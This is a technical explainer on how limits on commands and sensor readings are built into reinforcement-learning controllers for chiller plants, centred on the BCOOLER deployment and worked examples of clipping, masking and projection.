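# Safety constraints on reinforcement-learning controllers for physical plant: guaranteed limits on commands and predicted limits on sensor readings

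## The plant, its own controls and the learned controller

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the highest total score. Engineers use it to control physical plant such as cooling systems, distillation columns and power grids. A mistake can overheat a building, or make a machine shut itself down because too little water is passing through it. Engineers therefore limit both the program's commands and their effects on the plant.

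An action constraint is a limit on the commands the controller may send, such as keeping a chiller's target temperature between 40 and 52°F. An observation constraint is a limit on a sensor reading taken after the command, such as keeping the water leaving the plant no warmer than 45°F. The controller can guarantee that an action constraint holds because it chooses its own commands. It can only predict whether an observation constraint will hold, because the reading also depends on the plant, the weather and the demand for cooling.

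Water-cooled chiller plants, which cool many large buildings, are a good case to work from. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) described BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane ran on two such working plants, with energy savings of about 9% and 13%. They are unusually open about the limits they had to impose.

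### Two loops of water

A water-cooled chiller plant carries heat out of a building through two separate circuits of water. In one, the chilled-water loop, pumps push cold water through coils in the building's air handlers. Fans blow warm room air across the coils, and the water absorbs the heat. *WaterSense at Work* (2023), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives a temperature of 38 to 45°F for the water going to the coils and says it returns 10 to 20°F warmer.

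The chiller then cools the water again. Inside it, a refrigerant turns to gas in the evaporator, drawing heat from the returning water. A compressor raises the pressure of the gas, which turns back into liquid in the condenser, releasing its heat to the condenser-water loop. The water in that loop typically enters the condenser at 80 to 85°F, warms by another 10 to 20°F, and flows to an outdoor cooling tower. There, fans draw air past the water and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. Engineers measure the building's demand for cooling, called the load, in tons, and one ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat. Larger plants have several chillers, towers and pumps for capacity and backup.

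A chiller runs more efficiently when the temperatures of the two loops are closer together, so an operator can save electricity there by running the chilled water warmer and the condenser water colder. However, colder condenser water takes more work from the tower fans, and evaporation cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which depends on the temperature and humidity of the outside air. Warmer chilled water does less cooling per gallon, so the pumps may have to move more of it. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), a paper on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), describes a simulated plant in which chiller efficiency rose by roughly 3% for each kelvin of warmer chilled water, while pump power grew with about the cube of the flow. The best chilled-water supply temperature in that plant was about 7.75°C (46°F) at light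 load and about 5.6°C (42°F) at heavy load.

The load reaches the chiller through a long chain of equipment. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, traces a rise in load from the rooms outward. A room warms, so its air damper opens. The supply fan speeds up to keep the duct pressure steady, and the greater airflow warms the air leaving the cooling coil, so the coil's water valve opens. More water, or warmer water, returns to the plant, and the supply temperature drifts upward until the chiller raises its output. The chiller then rejects more heat, the condenser water warms, and the tower fans speed up. At some load the running chillers can no longer hold the supply temperature, and the plant has to start another. The supply-water temperature therefore depends on many changes that nobody in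 the plant room commanded.

### Layers of control

Every step in that chain has its own small controller. In *Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory*, a guide to a test facility at the US standards institute NIST, Pertzborn and Veronica (2021) divide such a local loop into four parts: a process, a measurement of it, a controller that compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator that carries out the correction. For a cooling coil, the measurement is the temperature of the air leaving the coil, and the actuator is a water valve. The controller usually uses PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In buildings, the rate-of-change term is normally set to zero. The NIST loops recompute the correction every ten seconds. Inside a chiller, the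 manufacturer's own packaged controller regulates the refrigeration cycle.

Such a loop works to reach its setpoint, a target value that a higher layer sets. It may fail to do so even when the setpoint is legitimate and the loop is working correctly. Suppose the tower has a setpoint of 60°F when the wet-bulb temperature is 70°F. The fans will run at full speed, and the water will stay above 70°F.

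The supervisory layer sits above the local loops and selects the setpoints and which machines run. In most plants it is a rule-based controller, a program of fixed rules that engineers wrote from experience and basic physics. Luo and colleagues call it the Sequence of Operations, which is the industry's term. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Chiller energy optimization systems versus building automation systems* gives a typical rule, which starts the next chiller if demand exceeds 90% of the running chillers' capacity, or if the supply water stays above its setpoint for five minutes.

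A rule-based controller already has limits. In an addendum to its guideline on control sequences, ASHRAE (2021) lists the values an engineer must supply for a chilled-water plant. Some limit commands, such as the lowest supply setpoint for each chiller and the highest for the plant (typically 60°F). Others limit physical conditions, such as the minimum water flow through each chiller and the minimum "lift", which is the temperature of the condenser water leaving the chiller minus that of the chilled water it supplies. The manufacturer recommends both minimums, and the plant has to maintain them by adjusting pumps, valves and fans.

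The plant also has interlocks, separate protective logic that trips or blocks equipment whatever the controller commands. For example, a flow switch stops a chiller when too little water passes through it. For plants with such switches and variable-speed condenser pumps, ASHRAE's commissioning notes call for the technician to slow the pump until flow falls to 110% of the switch's threshold and record that speed as the minimum, so that normal control does not trip the switch.

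A learned controller could attach to this stack at several points. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, distinguish four designs. The learned controller can adjust the gains of an existing PID loop. It can replace the loop and drive valves and fans directly; designers then tend to keep a separate constraint layer between it and the actuators. It can work with model predictive control, which plans ahead using an explicit model of the plant. Or it can write setpoints and schedules and leave the loops unchanged. By their account, adjusting gains intrudes least on an existing plant. Writing setpoints also requires little of the plant, only a schedule and a setpoint that an outside program can change.

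BCOOLER writes setpoints and switches equipment on and off. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the arrangement as tuning "the targets of a trusted controller". In the NIST laboratory, too, learning agents work at the supervisory level and PID loops control the valves. The learned controller therefore usually takes over the rule-based controller's job, and it can choose much the same settings. In another simulated plant from *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, the program chose the condenser-water setpoint and the number of running chillers. It learned to hold the condenser water about 4 kelvin above the wet-bulb temperature and to start the second chiller at a load of about 720 kilowatts, which is close to normal engineering practice. It improved on a well-tuned rule by only 1.3%.

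The main safety consequence of this arrangement is that a learned command passes through control logic written by others before any equipment moves. At the BCOOLER sites, the building management system, the computer that runs the plant, checked each recommendation and could alter it before passing it on. Local control loops then tracked the resulting setpoints. The plant accepted recommendations only after an operator flipped a switch, and an operator could flip it back to stop accepting them.

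### The decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly receives a state, picks an action and earns a reward, after which the environment moves to a new state. For BCOOLER, each step lasts five minutes. The state consists of 50 readings that give temperatures, flows and which machines are on. The action consists of 12 commands, including a water-temperature setpoint for each chiller, a condenser-water flow and the number of towers to run. The reward is the negative of the electricity the plant uses during the step, so using less electricity earns a higher reward.

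A policy, written π, is the rule that assigns an action to each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If a plant uses 40 kilowatt-hours in one step and 38 in the next (illustrative figures), and γ is 0.99, the return over those two steps is −40 − 0.99 × 38 = −77.62. Because weather and load vary, the program is designed to maximize the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes.

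With reward alone, the best policy would be to switch the plant off. Luo and colleagues therefore state a constrained problem, which reads as follows with slightly simplified notation:

maximise over π: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

subject to: x ≤ aₜ ≤ y, for every step t from 0 to T

and: c(sₜ, …, s_Tc) ≤ u

Here rₜ, aₜ and sₜ are the reward, action and state at step t, and E is the expected value under the policy. The bounds x and y are the lowest and highest permitted commands; at one of the two facilities they were 40 and 52°F for each chiller's setpoint. The function c reduces a series of sensor readings to one number, such as the highest supply-water temperature in the period, and u is the limit on that number. For a quantity that must not fall too low, such as a flow, c gives the lowest reading and the inequality is reversed.

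The observation constraint has its own horizon, Tc, separate from the energy horizon T, because, as Luo and colleagues explain, a command may affect energy use and a particular sensor on different timescales. A pump reaches a new flow within about five minutes, whereas stopping a chiller affects the plant for hours. However, the model used on the plants predicted both energy use and sensor readings 15 minutes ahead, and a hand-written rule took over the choice of how many chillers to run.

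The objective and the observation constraint often conflict. Warmer chilled water often saves energy, so a program that minimises energy will tend to raise the supply temperature until it reaches a limit, as BCOOLER did at times. The plant then spends long periods at that limit, where a small prediction error is enough to violate it.

### Why the two constraints differ in kind

The only unknown in the action constraint is aₜ, which the program itself produces. The program can therefore check each candidate action (a full set of commands) against the bounds and discard any that fall outside them before sending anything. BCOOLER does this, so Luo and colleagues say that it can meet its action constraints with certainty. That certainty covers the program's recommendations, but not changes the building management system makes afterwards. It also assumes that someone specified the right bounds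 and that the checking code is correct.

The observation constraint applies to states that do not yet exist when the program has to choose a command. Future sensor readings depend on the command, the equipment's response, the weather and how many people walk into the building. Luo and colleagues conclude that a guarantee may therefore be impossible. Their formula contains no probability, so it does not specify whether the limit must hold in every possible future, in most of them or on average. In operation they accepted a small amount of violation. They found it very hard to get people to say how heavily the program should weigh violations against energy use, so they built BCOOLER to satisfy the observation constraints provided that its prediction model is correct.

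The same number can mean different things in the two constraints. For example, a chiller setpoint of 45°F may not correspond to a limit of 45°F on the measured supply water temperature. Luo and colleagues report a plant where the sensor inside the chiller read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the supply pipe. The chiller controlled the water temperature using its own sensor, but the limit applied to the master sensor. The table compares their figures with two constructed cases. Every setpoint in the table is within the permitted range of 40 to 52°F.

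| Situation | Chiller setpoint | Measured supply water | Limit of 45°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high (Luo and colleagues) | 45°F | 43°F | holds |
| Same plant, setpoint raised | 47°F | 45°F | holds, just |
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F low (constructed) | 45°F | 47°F | broken |
| Load exceeds what the running chillers can cool (constructed) | 45°F | 48°F | broken |

BCOOLER learned the offset from data and chose the 47°F setpoint. Capping the setpoint at 45°F to protect the supply water would have forbidden that harmless command and permitted both of the harmful ones. The observation constraint doesn't directly limit the water temperature either. It applies to the master sensor's reading, so if that sensor were the faulty one, the water would be at 47°F when the reading was 45°F.

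A guaranteed limit on a command is easily mistaken for a guaranteed limit on a sensor reading. In a trial of learned heating control in houses, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a safety layer that blocked any thermostat setpoint below 17°C, and credits it with ensuring that the house "never dropped to unsafe temperatures". The layer guaranteed only that the setpoint would not go below 17°C. If the heating equipment had broken down or been unable to keep up with the weather, the rooms could have grown colder while the setpoint stayed at 17°C.

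## Listing the limits and deciding which kind each one is

Each limit has to be written as an inequality that the control program can evaluate. Before the live experiments, the BCOOLER team worked with Trane and the facility managers to write 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Luo and colleagues count this among the project's major difficulties. The managers could tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but they could not list every such situation in advance, and they had never needed to state their rules so exactly. The existing rule-based controller did only what engineers had specified for each circumstance. BCOOLER searches up to 100,000 candidate actions for the one with the lowest predicted energy use, so its designers had to write down which actions and conditions were not allowed.

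### Writing a limit as an inequality

The simplest entries on the BCOOLER list compare one number with a constant, such as a chiller setpoint with 42°F. Each observation constraint had to concern a single sensor that the controller's commands could affect, but its bound could be a formula. One of them read:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other letters stand for a mixture of plant readings and values that the facility manager chose. In a made-up example, a manager who asks for "colder water on hot days" might want 48°F water when the outdoor temperature, o₁, is 60°F or lower, 42°F water when it is 80°F or higher, and a straight line in between. The limit is 3°F above that line, but never more than h₃, say 50°F. At 70°F outside, the line gives 45°F, so the limit is 48°F. At 85°F outside, the limit is 45°F.

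Some limits must be converted into quantities that the available sensors measure. Each chiller has its own minimum flow, for example, but a plant may have only one meter for the total. ASHRAE has the engineer divide each running chiller's minimum flow by its design flow, take the highest ratio, and multiply it by the sum of the design flows. Suppose one chiller needs at least 400 gallons per minute and has a design flow of 1,000, while another needs 600 and has a design flow of 1,200. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.5, so the total must be at least 0.5 × 2,200 = 1,100. Adding the two minimums would give only 1,000. Because the water divides in proportion to design flow, the larger chiller would then receive about 545, which is less than the 600 it needs.

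Plain-language rules also tend to leave out timing. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes writing safety requirements for a robot that helps people dress, using FRET, a tool that turns structured English into logical formulas. The tool requires explicit timing, which exposed vague assumptions about time in the original sentences. It could not supply the right figure, however, and a well-formed formula could still be the wrong rule. "Keep the supply water below 45°F" also leaves out how long the water can be too warm before the rule is broken. BCOOLER's version limits the highest reading in the period, so one warm reading breaks it. In ASHRAE's staging rules, by contrast, one of the conditions for starting another chiller is that the supply water has been 2°F above its setpoint for 15 minutes.

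If managers gave a price for each violation instead of a limit, the program could weigh violations against energy, but the BCOOLER team found such prices hard to obtain. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict comfort limit with a priced one in simulated buildings, using the same planning program for both. The price that worked best on the training scenarios scored 3.9% worse than the strict limit on 48 new buildings, and 11.6% worse in the Phoenix climate. The energy cost of staying comfortable varied between buildings, so a price that was high enough in one was too low in another. The priced version did better, by up to 28%, only when the score gave comfort very little weight, and few operators would give so little weight to a limit that protects equipment.

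### A test for sorting limits

A limit is an action constraint if a program can check, at the moment it sends a command, that the command obeys the limit. The program may use only the command, its own records and the readings it already has. If the check depends on a reading that no sensor has taken yet, the limit is an observation constraint.

| Limit | What the check needs | Kind |
|---|---|---|
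| Chiller setpoint between 40 and 52°F | The proposed setpoint | Action |
| Setpoint changes by at most 2°F per step (constructed figure) | The proposed setpoint and the one now in force | Action |
| No command to stop a chiller within two hours of starting it | The proposed command, a clock and the recorded start time | Action |
| Supply water no warmer than 45°F | A temperature reading after the command | Observation |
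| Flow through each chiller above the manufacturer's minimum | A flow reading after the command | Observation |

Whether a program can guarantee the two-hour rule depends on how the rule is worded. In BCOOLER's version, a chiller should not turn on and off more than once every two hours. A program can guarantee that it will not send an early stop command, but not that the chiller will run for two hours, because an interlock may trip it.

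The same rule makes the supply-temperature limit harder to keep. Before stopping a chiller, BCOOLER has to predict whether the remaining chillers can carry the load for the next two hours, because it may be unable to restart the stopped one for some time. Another limit concerned how evenly the chillers shared the running hours over several weeks. The team dealt with it by not letting BCOOLER choose the order in which chillers start.

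Designers may decide not to guarantee a limit even when they could. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), a case study from an Australian university, the program loses reward for switching chillers frequently, but it can still do so if the saving is large enough.

Minimum flow is easy to misclassify because the flow a controller requests is a separate quantity from the flow that actually passes through a chiller. At one site, BCOOLER could request between 700 and 5,400 gallons per minute from the condenser-water pumps, and that range is an action constraint. On the chilled-water side, Trane's *Minimum Evaporator Flow Rate* explains that when water moves too slowly through the evaporator tubes, it stops being turbulent, less heat passes into the refrigerant, and the chiller may trip on low refrigerant temperature. The published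 minimums apply to plain water and may be too low for a loop that contains glycol, an antifreeze, so the list should record which fluid each figure assumes.

A model can make an observation constraint look like an action constraint. In one of their designs, Chen and colleagues use a model of each room to work out which airflow and heating commands should keep the next temperature within the comfort band, and replace any other command with the nearest one in that set. The program can check whether a command is in the set from present values alone. The comfort limit is still an observation constraint, though, because the check applies to the predicted temperature, and the real temperature may differ.

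### Command limits that depend on a sensor

Some command limits depend on a current sensor reading. For example, the minimum lift between the condenser water and the chilled water can set such a limit. Suppose the minimum is 20°F and the chilled-water sensor reads 44°F (constructed figures). The program must then request condenser water of at least 64°F. It has both numbers before it sends the command, so this is an action constraint, and the program can guarantee that the command is at least 20°F above the reading. But if the sensor reads 2°F low, the chilled water is really at 46°F. A request for 64°F then passes the check but gives a lift of only 18°F, even if the tower meets it exactly. The reading may also be old, since BCOOLER could fill a short gap in the data with an earlier measurement.

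The minimum number of running chillers can depend on sensors in the same way. ASHRAE calculates the required cooling in tons by multiplying the flow in gallons per minute by the difference between the return temperature and the supply setpoint, then dividing by 24. With 1,200 gallons per minute returning at 56°F and a setpoint of 44°F, the result is 600 tons, and a plant with 500-ton chillers needs two of them. If the flow meter reads 30% low, the result is 420 tons, or 84% of one chiller's capacity, so a rule that starts the second chiller at 90% would leave it off.

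ASHRAE allows for this failure by adding a condition that uses a different sensor. If the supply water stays 2°F above its setpoint for 15 minutes, another chiller starts regardless of the calculated load. The formula also uses the supply setpoint instead of the measured supply temperature. ASHRAE does this because the setpoint changes less abruptly, but it also means that one fewer sensor can make the calculated load wrong.

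### Replacing a sensor limit with a command limit

Engineers can sometimes replace an observation constraint with an action constraint strict enough to imply it. ASHRAE does this for minimum flow. In some plants, a technician finds the pump speed that delivers the minimum flow through the running chillers, and the control program never commands a lower speed. In others, the program keeps the pressure setpoint above a floor, usually around 5 psi, that is high enough to push the largest chiller's minimum flow through a bypass valve. The program can check either floor with certainty and needs no prediction. The floor protects the chillers as long as the pumps, valves and pipes behave as they did when the engineers chose it.

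The floor has to suit the most demanding case, so it can waste electricity in others. Suppose the floor is 600 gallons per minute and a smaller chiller is running that needs only 500 (constructed figures). If pump power grows with the cube of the flow, the pumps use about 1.7 times as much electricity as they need to. This may still be worthwhile, because pumps are a modest expense at low flow and the alternative is a tripped chiller.

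A supply-temperature limit is a worse candidate for a guaranteed limit on commands. At the BCOOLER plant with the miscalibrated sensor, a 45°F cap on the setpoint would have ruled out the 47°F command that met the limit, and produced 43°F water instead. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* gives a rate of about 3% per kelvin, so the unnecessary 2°F (1.1 K) of cooling would increase the chiller's electricity use by about 3%.

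A cap that allowed for a sensor error of 2°F in either direction would have to be 43°F. With the sensors as they were, the water would then have measured 41°F, and the chiller would have used nearly 7% more electricity. In total, BCOOLER saved 9% of the plant's electricity at one site and 13% at the other.

Google made this kind of trade-off in the data-centre controller that BCOOLER builds on. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that they deliberately restricted the controller to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, giving up some energy savings. Savings still averaged around 30%, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They do not say how much more energy a wider range would have saved.

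### Conflicting limits

Several of BCOOLER's action constraints used values that the facility managers had chosen, and in some situations the combined limits left no permitted command. The team noticed because the program produced no output in some control steps, which returns the plant to its rule-based controller. They traced the problem back through the rounds of filtering to the limits that conflicted, and worked out a repair with Trane.

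There is a systematic way to do this. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) defines an irreducible infeasible subsystem as a set of limits that cannot all hold, although any smaller selection from it can. A method called a deletion filter finds one by removing limits one at a time and checking whether a solution appears. Take a constructed case in which a chiller's setpoint is now 50°F and four limits apply:

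- Range: the setpoint must be between 40 and 52°F.
- Step: it may change by at most 2°F, so it must be between 48 and 52°F.
- Hot day: it must be 46°F or lower when the outdoor air is above 85°F, as it has just become.
- Lift: it must be 52°F or lower, given the present condenser-water temperature.

Removing the range limit does not resolve the conflict, so the engineer leaves it out. Removing the step limit makes 46°F possible, so that limit is part of the conflict and the engineer puts it back. Removing the hot-day limit makes 48°F possible, so the engineer puts it back too. Removing the lift limit does not resolve the conflict either, so the conflict is between the step limit and the hot-day limit.

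The filter stops at the first conflict it finds. The same model can contain other conflicts of very different sizes (*Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, 2026), so the engineer should run the filter again after each repair. *OptiChat* (2025) describes a program that isolates the conflicting limits and explains the result and the model in ordinary language to people who do not write such models. On models with no solution, the program took less than a minute, while experts with the same diagnostic tools typically took 23 to 55 minutes.

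Sometimes the plant cannot meet a limit. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house with a heat pump that could heat but not cool. A test could begin with the room outside its comfort bounds, and no command could correct that at once, so they had to express their strict limit as a very heavy penalty. Chen and colleagues wrote a rule for such cases that puts reducing the violation as far as possible ahead of energy.

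### Limits that are too tight

A limit that is merely too tight is harder to notice, because the program still produces commands. The BCOOLER team found several by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller, which had taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. In one live experiment, both controllers also broke some of the observation constraints, which Luo and colleagues attribute partly to limits that were too tight.

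That explanation is plausible, but the records would look the same if the plant had been breaking a sound limit for years without anyone checking. An engineer needs to know what the limit is for to tell which is the case.

Enforcing a limit too strictly can waste energy. As Liebeskind and colleagues increased the penalty on violations in the simulated house, the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour of discomfort (one kelvin outside the bounds for one hour) grew about a hundredfold.

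### Relaxing a limit safely

The BCOOLER team and Trane adjusted the limits until the program behaved as they expected. Luo and colleagues do not say which limits they relaxed or by how much, so a reader cannot judge whether the changes removed any protection.

In the constructed conflict above, deleting the step limit would give the program a command to send, but the limit may be there because sudden changes can trip a chiller. A better repair is to let the hot-day rule take effect gradually. The setpoint would fall from 50 to 48 and then to 46°F, in two steps over ten minutes, which keeps both protections. ASHRAE's guideline includes a step that reduces the load on running chillers before another one starts, to prevent trips. Its notes say that modern machines often do not need this step, and advise engineers to "leave it if unsure".

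It helps to record why each limit exists. *Plenty to FRET About* recommends keeping every formal rule linked to all the hazards behind it, even after merging duplicates, because different hazards can lead to the same rule. If only one link is kept, an engineer who later eliminates that hazard may delete a rule that still protects against another.

Engineers can also decide in advance which limits to relax. At the Australian university, experts ranked the violations by seriousness before training began. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) describes a controller that has a ranked list of permitted relaxations and reports failure if none of them produces a solution. Some limits may need only a narrow exception. ASHRAE requires each combination of running chillers to stay in use for at least 15 minutes, but waives this when equipment in that combination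 becomes unavailable.

### Limits nobody wrote down

Searching for conflicts will not reveal a missing limit, because a missing limit causes none. Such a limit may never have mattered under the old controller. BCOOLER's historical data came from a rule-based controller that kept many commands at the same value throughout, so operators had little chance to learn what other values would do.

The plant's existing control code contains some of the limits. *RISK* (2026) describes software that reads the programs in a plant's industrial controllers and extracts actuator limits, limits on rates of change, and interlocks. It will miss any unprogrammed limit that the old controller happened to stay within, but engineers may find such limits by looking for commands that the learned controller issues and the old one never did. Operators can also help identify limits. Both Trane and the BCOOLER team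 could switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and any such occasion may point to a limit that belongs on the list.

A listed limit can also have no effect. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the limits. If an engineer writes a limit of 45 in degrees Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, water at 12°C passes the check, although it is 54°F and well above the limit. The opposite mistake, a Celsius limit on a Fahrenheit sensor, is obvious at once because every reading fails. The team turned the data problems from the first site into a checklist, which made the same checks much quicker at the second site.

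## Building limits on commands into the controller

Deducting reward for a forbidden command discourages the controller from issuing it but does not guarantee that it won't at any particular step, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out. If a limit must always hold, the designer has to add code between the learned program and the plant to let only permitted commands through. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that real systems rarely execute a neural network's output directly, and treats this intermediate code as part of the control architecture.

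Limits on commands are commonly built into the controller in five ways. The table applies each to a hypothetical chiller whose setpoint is 44°F and may change by at most 1°F per step, so the next setpoint must be between 43 and 45°F. Without the limit, the learned program would choose 46.3°F.

| Method | Result | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Generate only permitted candidates | 46.3°F is never on the list, and the program picks the best of, say, 43.5, 44, 44.5 and 45°F | Mixtures of switches and setpoints, if the program can score enough candidates in time |
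| Masking | The program can choose only among permitted options | Discrete choices, and continuous commands when the permitted set has a simple shape |
| Clipping | 45°F | Continuous commands that each have their own range |
| Projection | 45°F | Continuous commands with limits that link several of them |
| Replacement | 44°F, the setpoint already in force | Discrete or continuous commands, if a permitted substitute is always available |

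All five rely on a test of whether the limits permit a command. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write this test as φ(s, a), which equals 1 if command a is verified as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The permitted set, written P(s) here, contains every command for which φ(s, a) = 1.

### Generating only permitted candidates

BCOOLER searches a list of candidate commands instead of using a network to output one. Luo and colleagues chose this design partly because they found it difficult to build a network whose outputs satisfied the complex combination of limits.

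The search has to reduce each continuous command to a short list of values. At one site, seven of the twelve commands were continuous: three chiller setpoints, the cooling-tower temperature, the condenser-water flow, the chilled-water pressure and a setpoint for "free cooling", in which cold weather cools the water without the chillers' compressors. The other five were whole numbers, such as how many pumps to run. Four values for each continuous command give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and the whole-number commands have 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 432. Together they give about 7.1 million combinations, consistent with Luo and colleagues' figure of around 10 million. BCOOLER has to decide within a minute of receiving fresh readings, which is too little time to score every combination.

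The program draws the continuous values at random, with more of them close to the previous command. The size of each change follows a log-uniform distribution, in which every doubling is equally likely. In a hypothetical case where the smallest permitted change is 0.5°F and the largest is 4°F, a change between 0.5 and 1°F would be as likely as one between 2 and 4°F. This allows fine adjustments and a few larger moves. The sampling also enforces any limit on the change per step, because the program never draws a larger change.

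BCOOLER then builds each candidate one command at a time, applying the relevant limits before adding the next command. Suppose each condenser-water pump must carry between 1,000 and 1,800 gallons per minute (gpm), and the program is checking total flows of 1,500, 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500 gpm with one, two or three pumps (illustrative figures). One pump suits only 1,500 gpm, two suit 2,500 or 3,500, and three suit 3,500 or 4,500, so the program keeps five of the 12 pairs. Each pair would have appeared in about 590,000 of the 7.1 million combinations, so this check leaves about 2.9 million, and the program never has to list the rest.

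With all the limits applied, BCOOLER typically generated about 100,000 candidate commands. If it generated more, it kept each one with probability 100,000/N, where N was the number generated. This random sampling may discard the command that would have saved the most energy, but all the commands it keeps are still within the limits.

The limits also hold when BCOOLER explores. In 5% of steps, it tries a command that looks promising but has uncertain effects, and it chooses that command from the same filtered list.

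If the limits leave only a narrow band of setpoints, all four sampled values may fall outside it, and the list will be empty even though a permitted command exists. An engineer investigating an empty list should therefore try a finer search before concluding that the limits conflict.

### Masking

Masking suits a network that assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of options. The program sets the probability of every forbidden option to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to 1. If π(a|s) is the original probability of option a in state s, the masked probability is:

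π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) × π(a|s) ÷ (sum of π(b|s) over all permitted options b)

In a hypothetical plant, two chillers are running, and the program may not stop either because both started less than two hours ago. The network gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to running zero, one, two and three chillers. The mask removes the options of running zero or one. The probability of running two becomes 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and that of running three becomes 0.4. If the network instead gives each option a score, the program picks the highest-scoring permitted option.

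The program normally has to check every option, so the work grows in proportion to the number of options. Checking four chiller counts is easy, but checking millions of combinations is much harder.

For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the network's full output range to fit the permitted range. If the full range is 40 to 52°F and the permitted range is 43 to 49°F, an output of 50°F is 10/12 of the way up the full range, so the program sends a setpoint of 48°F, which is 10/12 of the way up the permitted range. Their version requires each command to have its own permitted interval, centred in the full range.

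Separate limits on each command cannot exactly represent a limit that links two commands. Suppose two flows can each reach 3,200 gpm but must not exceed 5,400 gpm together. Capping each at 2,700 would satisfy the joint limit but would also forbid running them at 3,000 and 2,400, which the limits allow. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking to any convex set of commands, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted combinations is also permitted. It tests three such masks on four benchmarks, and two of the masks perform well.

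BCOOLER also uses a form of masking for its two operating modes, free cooling and ordinary mechanical cooling. It always outputs commands for both modes, and the plant ignores those that do not apply to the current one.

### Clipping and limits on change

Clipping moves a command that is outside its range to the nearest end of the range. With lower bound x and upper bound y, the clipped command is:

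a′ = min(y, max(x, a))

A limit on the change per step narrows the range. If the previous command was p and the largest permitted change is δ, the lower bound becomes the larger of x and p − δ, and the upper bound becomes the smaller of y and p + δ. For example, with a full range of 40 to 52°F, a previous setpoint of 44°F and a change limit of 1°F, the bounds are 43 and 45°F. A proposed setpoint of 46.3°F then becomes 45°F. If the previous setpoint were 51.5°F, the bounds would be 50.5 and 52°F.

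The value of p must be the setpoint in force. Suppose the program last sent 44°F, but the building management system then changed the setpoint to 46°F. If the program still uses 44°F for p, it will accept a new command of 43°F, and the chiller's setpoint will drop by 3°F in one step.

Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, build both limits into the network's output. They designed the method for robots, whose joints have different speed limits. The network produces an unrestricted number u for each command, and the program sends:

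a = p + R × u ÷ √(1 + u²)

R is the largest move the limits allow in the direction of u. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the command stays within the permitted range whatever the network outputs. With p at 44°F and R at 1°F, u = 2 gives about 44.9°F, and even u = 100 gives slightly less than the 45°F limit. Clipping can produce the same commands, but it turns every output above 45°F into 45°F, which makes it harder for training to correct the network's errors.

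### Projection for limits that link several commands

Clipping treats each command separately, so it can miss a joint limit. In a hypothetical plant, two groups of pumps may each deliver up to 3,200 gpm, but their shared pipe can carry only 5,400 gpm. If the program proposes 3,000 gpm for each group, clipping changes neither command, even though the total of 6,000 gpm exceeds the pipe's capacity.

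Projection replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one:

a′ = the command b in P(s) that minimises ½‖b − a‖²

Here ‖b − a‖ is the straight-line distance between the two commands. In the pump example, the total has to fall by 600 gpm. Taking 300 gpm from each flow leaves both at 2,700 gpm, at a distance of √(300² + 300²), or about 424 gpm. Taking all 600 gpm from one flow would also satisfy the cap, but the distance would be 600 gpm. Projection therefore sets both flows to 2,700 gpm.

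When the only limit at issue is a single shared cap, the program could also scale all the flows down by the same percentage. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (Helm, Doerr and colleagues, 2026), a study of production and inventory planning, shows that scaling is not enough when several limits interact. Suppose the program proposes 3,200 and 2,600 gpm, and the second group must deliver at least 2,500. Scaling gives about 2,979 and 2,421, which breaks the minimum. Raising the second flow to 2,500 then brings the total to 5,479, which breaks the cap again. The program must account for both limits at once to find the nearest command that meets them, which is 2,900 and 2,500.

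If the permitted set is convex, there is only one nearest command. If the limits are also linear, as these are, finding it is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that software can solve quickly. Helm and colleagues' program, which includes a projection of this kind, took milliseconds per decision even in networks with 100 items.

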